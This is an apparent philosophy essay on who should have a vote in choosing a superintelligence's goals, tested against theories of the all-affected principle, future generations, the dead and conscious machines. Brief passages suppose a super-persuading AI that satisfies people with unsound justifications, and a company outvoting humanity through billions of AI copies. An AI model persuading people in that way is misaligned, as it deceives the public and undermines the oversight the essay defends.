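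Bauböck's *A pluralist theory of citizenship* explains more clearly what this duty would require of governments. People outside a country have a claim to be heard before it makes a decision that affects them, and its government must take their interests into account. At present they usually depend on their own government to complain for them, often after the decision. But Bauböck reserves membership of the demos for people with a legitimate stake in a particular community's self-government. He thinks Goodin's argument is coherent but assumes its conclusion, because people have an interest in setting a legislature's agenda only if they already have a right to authorise that legislature.

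Bauböck assumes a world of many self-governing communities, each with outsiders. He distinguishes members, who vote, from outsiders, who are only heard. If a superintelligence acted for all humanity, no human would be an outsider, so this distinction would not exclude anyone from the founding decision. It could still apply to particular decisions if towns kept control of their own affairs.

Lagerspetz reaches a similar position after criticising the all-affected principle. He thinks people usually have a right to be heard on decisions that significantly affect their lives. Depending on the setting, this may be a right to receive information, answer criticism, appeal, sue or demand that the decision-makers reconsider. Universities, hospitals and firms often recognise such rights, but they usually consult people as members of groups and don't give everyone an equal share of power.

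Lagerspetz thinks an equal vote requires more than being affected. On his view, he has the same vote as everyone else in Finland because the Finnish parliament acts in his name, as a citizen, even when its laws make no difference to him. The United States government may affect him more than his own does. He thinks that might oblige it to consider his interests, but doesn't entitle him to vote in its elections.

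A superintelligence that followed humanity's collective instructions would act in everyone's name. Lagerspetz applies the claim to equal power only to the modern state, but his reason for it seems to apply to this system too. Someone who shares his reasons for rejecting the all-affected principle could therefore still hold that everyone should have an equal vote on the system's goals. The argument would not cover a system that affected everyone but acted only for a company's shareholders.

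If people were owed only a hearing, a superintelligence might be able to give one to all eight billion of them at once, while an official who spent five minutes on each person would need about 76,000 years. But Stilz points out that a benevolent monarch could also hear his subjects' cases and appoint advocates for them without giving them any power over his decisions. A hearing protects people only if it can change the result, so they would need an appeal to a body that could overrule the system, or at least delay it.

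A super-persuader of the kind Bostrom and colleagues imagine could satisfy everyone who asked for a justification, whether or not the justification was sound. A duty to give people reasons would therefore mean little unless they had an independent way to check what the system told them.

Stilz distinguishes the requirement to weigh people's interests fairly, which she calls substantive justification, from the requirement to give them influence over the decision, which she calls procedural justification. The first is part of nearly every moral theory, but it doesn't require democracy. Replacing a vote with a duty to consider everyone's interests therefore avoids Goodin's conclusion by giving up the distinctively democratic part of the principle.

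### Inequality, injury and alien rule

Some critics agree that it can be wrong to affect people who have no say, but think the principle misdescribes what is wrong about it. Zoltan Miklosi argues in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* that inequality fully explains the wrong, without appeal to exclusion. With the Barsebäck reactors, for example, Sweden could put Copenhagen at risk, and the Danes had little control over Sweden in return. If Denmark had had a reactor just as close to a Swedish city, Danes would still have had no vote on the Swedish plant, but the two countries would have had similar power over each other, and the Danes' complaint would seem weaker.

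On this diagnosis, a superintelligence should leave no group with much more power than the rest. An equal worldwide vote would be one way to do this. Giving every town control of an equal share of the system's resources might be another, and so might agreeing not to build the system. But a machine that took instructions from nobody would also leave people equal, since they would all be powerless, and most of them would presumably still object. Miklosi could answer that the machine would then be the superior party. That seems a fair reply, but it means that people need some control over the system as well as equality with one another.

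Saunders (2012) argues in *Defining the demos* that we should ask what anyone may do before asking who should decide. Any group may run its affairs for its members' mutual benefit, just as an individual may run her own life, but it must not injure outsiders. If it respects that limit, there is no democratic objection to how the group formed. Outsiders need a vote only when the group can't avoid injuring them.

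This would settle the town's choice between new mains and a canal. The town may not choose the canal, because it would take water from 500 farmers, but it may choose the mains without asking anyone else. The patients in Malawi who might have got a clinic with the same money lose a possible benefit, but the town doesn't injure them by laying its own pipes. Saunders therefore blocks the step that did most to enlarge Goodin's electorate. His proposal also protects the farmers better than a joint ballot, which they would lose by 4,000 votes to 500.

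Saunders's view works less well for a flood bank that raises the water downstream by five centimetres, because people will disagree about whether that is an injury. Some decisions will also injure somebody whichever way they go. In a drought, farms fail if drinking water has priority, and people go thirsty if irrigation does. The view applies most clearly to the founding decision. A group that builds a superintelligence can't keep the risk to itself, so it must, on this view, either not build the system or accept outsiders' claim to a vote. Saunders would still reject the all-affected principle, but he would give the whole world a say in the founding if it went ahead.

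Stilz is more sceptical of voting itself. One argument for the all-affected principle is that people rule themselves when they have a say in what affects them. She replies that someone with one vote among billions has negligible influence on the result and may well lose. If a large party at a restaurant votes on what each guest will eat, each has less control over her dinner than if she ordered it herself.

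A majority can also impose itself on a people who never agreed to share an electorate with it. Stilz imagines that the United States had annexed its occupation zone in Germany after the Second World War and held a referendum in the combined territory. The Americans would have outvoted the Germans, and giving everyone an equal vote would not have made the annexation legitimate.

She thinks people govern themselves when they share a commitment to a joint enterprise and to the way it makes decisions. She often disagrees with her university colleagues about whom to hire, but would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even to hire the candidate she preferred. Such a group doesn't have to vote. Its members might freely agree that a wise monarch was good at interpreting their shared commitments and leave daily decisions to that person, as long as they could change the arrangement.

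A superintelligence could apparently take the monarch's place. It would need people's free and informed acceptance, which they would have to be able to withdraw. Stilz allows that the threat of rebellion might give people enough power to do this in a simple society where a ruler depends on their cooperation. A superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation, so the power to revoke its authority would have to be part of its design.

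Humanity as a whole probably doesn't share the commitments that Stilz requires, and her view favours dividing political units over merging them. She would give separate institutions to a group with a territory and reasonably just aims if this didn't impose too great a burden. A superintelligence could strengthen many groups' claims to separate institutions by making that burden small. For example, it might follow different instructions in Quebec and Catalonia. But the decision to build it can't be divided, because building it would expose both places to the risk even if only one accepted it.

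Stilz also leaves open one argument for a world vote. Equal votes publicly recognise people as equals, and she accepts that this often makes democracy a requirement of justice within a state, but she doesn't say whether the same is true worldwide. If the system that ran the world permanently gave a few people's wishes more weight than everyone else's, it would be hard to say that the rest had the same standing.

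### Those who are affected but cannot vote

Everyone in these examples is an adult who could vote, but the all-affected principle refers to interests, which many beings that can't vote also have. If the town dug its canal, a fish in the drained river would have far more at stake than a shopper who paid slightly more for vegetables. If having interests at stake is enough for a vote, the electorate must expand beyond "virtually everyone in the world" to include beings like the fish. Being affected is not enough if a voter must also be able to act politically.

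Beckman has treated the claims of future generations as part of the all-affected principle. Lagerspetz thinks this is a mistake, because people who don't exist yet are not political agents. We could appoint a commissioner to speak for them, but representation counts as participation only when the people represented can authorise their representative, and people born in three hundred years can't appoint or dismiss anyone today. Lagerspetz would judge such an office by whether it leads to morally better decisions, not by whether future people have a right to it.

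This reasoning supports distinguishing between having interests that count and having a right to take part. It doesn't show that future people's interests count for less. Infants can't authorise a guardian either, and nobody concludes that their interests count for less. Lagerspetz would say that the guardians Goodin accepts protect people's interests without including those people in the decision.

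Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, defends the principle by denying that we can affect people who live several generations from now. If he is right, leaving them out of the electorate doesn't violate the principle. A well-known argument for such a view is that large policies change who meets whom and when they have children. Someone born a few centuries later would therefore never have existed under a different policy, so the policy we chose didn't make her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

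If that is right, the founders of a superintelligence could give it goals that would make life miserable in three hundred years, and the people alive then would have no claim under the principle. The founders would still have acted very badly. So even if Tännsjö can show that the principle need not include distant generations, something else must explain what we owe them.

Giving future people votes creates the opposite problem. In Bowman's collection, Arrhenius suggests that "guardian angels" could vote on their behalf, and finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the version of utilitarianism that counts adding happy people as a gain. A simplified example shows how. Suppose a policy would cost each of the 8 billion people now alive 2 units of well-being and would lead to the birth of 20 billion extra people, each with a life worth 1 unit.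 If votes are proportional to stakes, and a life worth living counts as a stake, then the result is:

Against: 8 billion × 2 = 16 billion

For: 20 billion × 1 = 20 billion

The policy passes even though everyone now alive would vote against it. A superintelligence that counted votes this way might be required to create as many people as it could, as long as their lives were just good enough to raise the total.

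The dead may have a claim as well. Bengtson argues that the version of the principle based on actual effects includes them, because harming them or changing their legal position is enough to give them a claim to inclusion. Suppose a woman leaves her house to a town for use as a library and the council turns it into a car park. The council seems to have wronged her. One could reply that she no longer has any interests, and that we feel a duty because of her survivors or because living people want their own wills to be respected. If Bengtson is right, the founding of a superintelligence gives a claim to every dead person who hoped that some cause, language or religion would outlast them. A system might reconstruct many of their wishes from what they wrote, but the dead could not correct its mistakes.

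In Bowman's collection, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg examine the position of AI systems. They distinguish "patiency", having interests that deserve political concern, from "agency", the ability to act or make judgements politically. An AI system that pursues a goal has interests in a very thin sense, since things can go well or badly for that goal. A virus has interests in the same sense, so the all-affected principle must count only interests of a more demanding kind if it is to exclude viruses from the vote.

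One option is to count only the interests of beings that can form and follow a plan of life. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg think this excludes too much, because it implies that young children's interests don't deserve political consideration. They prefer to count the interests of any being with conscious experiences, which includes many animals and would include a conscious machine. For a vote, they also require agency. This requirement makes sense because supporters of the all-affected principle usually want affected people to have some control over decisions, and only an agent can exercise control.

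The table shows whom each test would admit to a decision that affected all of them.

| | Conscious interests are enough | Agency is also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Competent adults | in | in |
| Infants | in | out |
| People born in three hundred years | in, if we can affect them | out |
| The dead | in, if their interests survive them | out |
| Fish in the drained river | in, if they are conscious | out |
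| A conscious machine that can't make political judgements | in | out |
| A machine that makes political judgements but feels nothing | out | out |
| A conscious machine that makes political judgements | in | in |

The last row matters most for a worldwide electorate. Software is easy to copy, so if each copy counted as a separate voter, a company that ran nine billion copies of a qualifying machine could outvote humanity. Someone would have to decide how many voters the copies counted as. The superintelligence might also belong in that row, and the choice of its goals would affect it more than anyone. But it would not yet exist at the founding, so it would be in the same position as future people.

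An agency requirement keeps the electorate within the limits most people expect, but it doesn't show that being affected justifies a vote. It also doesn't answer Nozick's objection, because the suitors in his example are competent adults with a great deal at stake. A person's claim to vote on a decision must therefore depend on at least two conditions besides its effect on her: that she is able to take part, and that no one else has a prior right to make the decision. At the founding of a superintelligence, every competent adult alive seems to meet both.

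### A worldwide vote without the principle

The philosopher Vuko Andrić, another contributor to Bowman's collection, distinguishes two ways of arguing from affected interests to global democracy. The familiar one, which he calls the Demos-Based Argument, holds that people have a claim to participation or representation in decisions that affect their interests, so decisions that affect people worldwide need a worldwide electorate. He concludes that the argument fails because nothing adequately justifies this claim, including the most promising defence, which is utilitarian.

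Andrić instead proposes the Direct Argument, in which a utilitarian judges institutions by how well they serve everyone's interests. If global democracy would serve those interests better than the alternatives, we should want it. The argument doesn't require first working out who has a claim to vote on what, such as whether a stranger has a right to vote on a town's water mains.

The result then depends on predictions about how institutions would behave. Stilz doubts that a world democracy would currently produce fairer results than international courts and regulators, since voters know little about distant people and tend to favour their compatriots. Lagerspetz rejects the all-affected principle as a foundation for global democracy, but thinks that problems such as global warming may need strong worldwide institutions, and that these may need democratic elements to prevent abuses of power.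 A worldwide vote on a superintelligence's goals has a similar justification. A company or a single state that chose the goals alone would be tempted to neglect everyone else, and if the system obeyed, the choice might be irreversible.

The utilitarian argument also counts the well-being of infants, animals and future people, even though they have no votes. But it supports a worldwide electorate only while voting produces better results than other methods. If people could reliably confirm that a superintelligence served everyone's interests better without elections, a utilitarian would have no reason to keep them.
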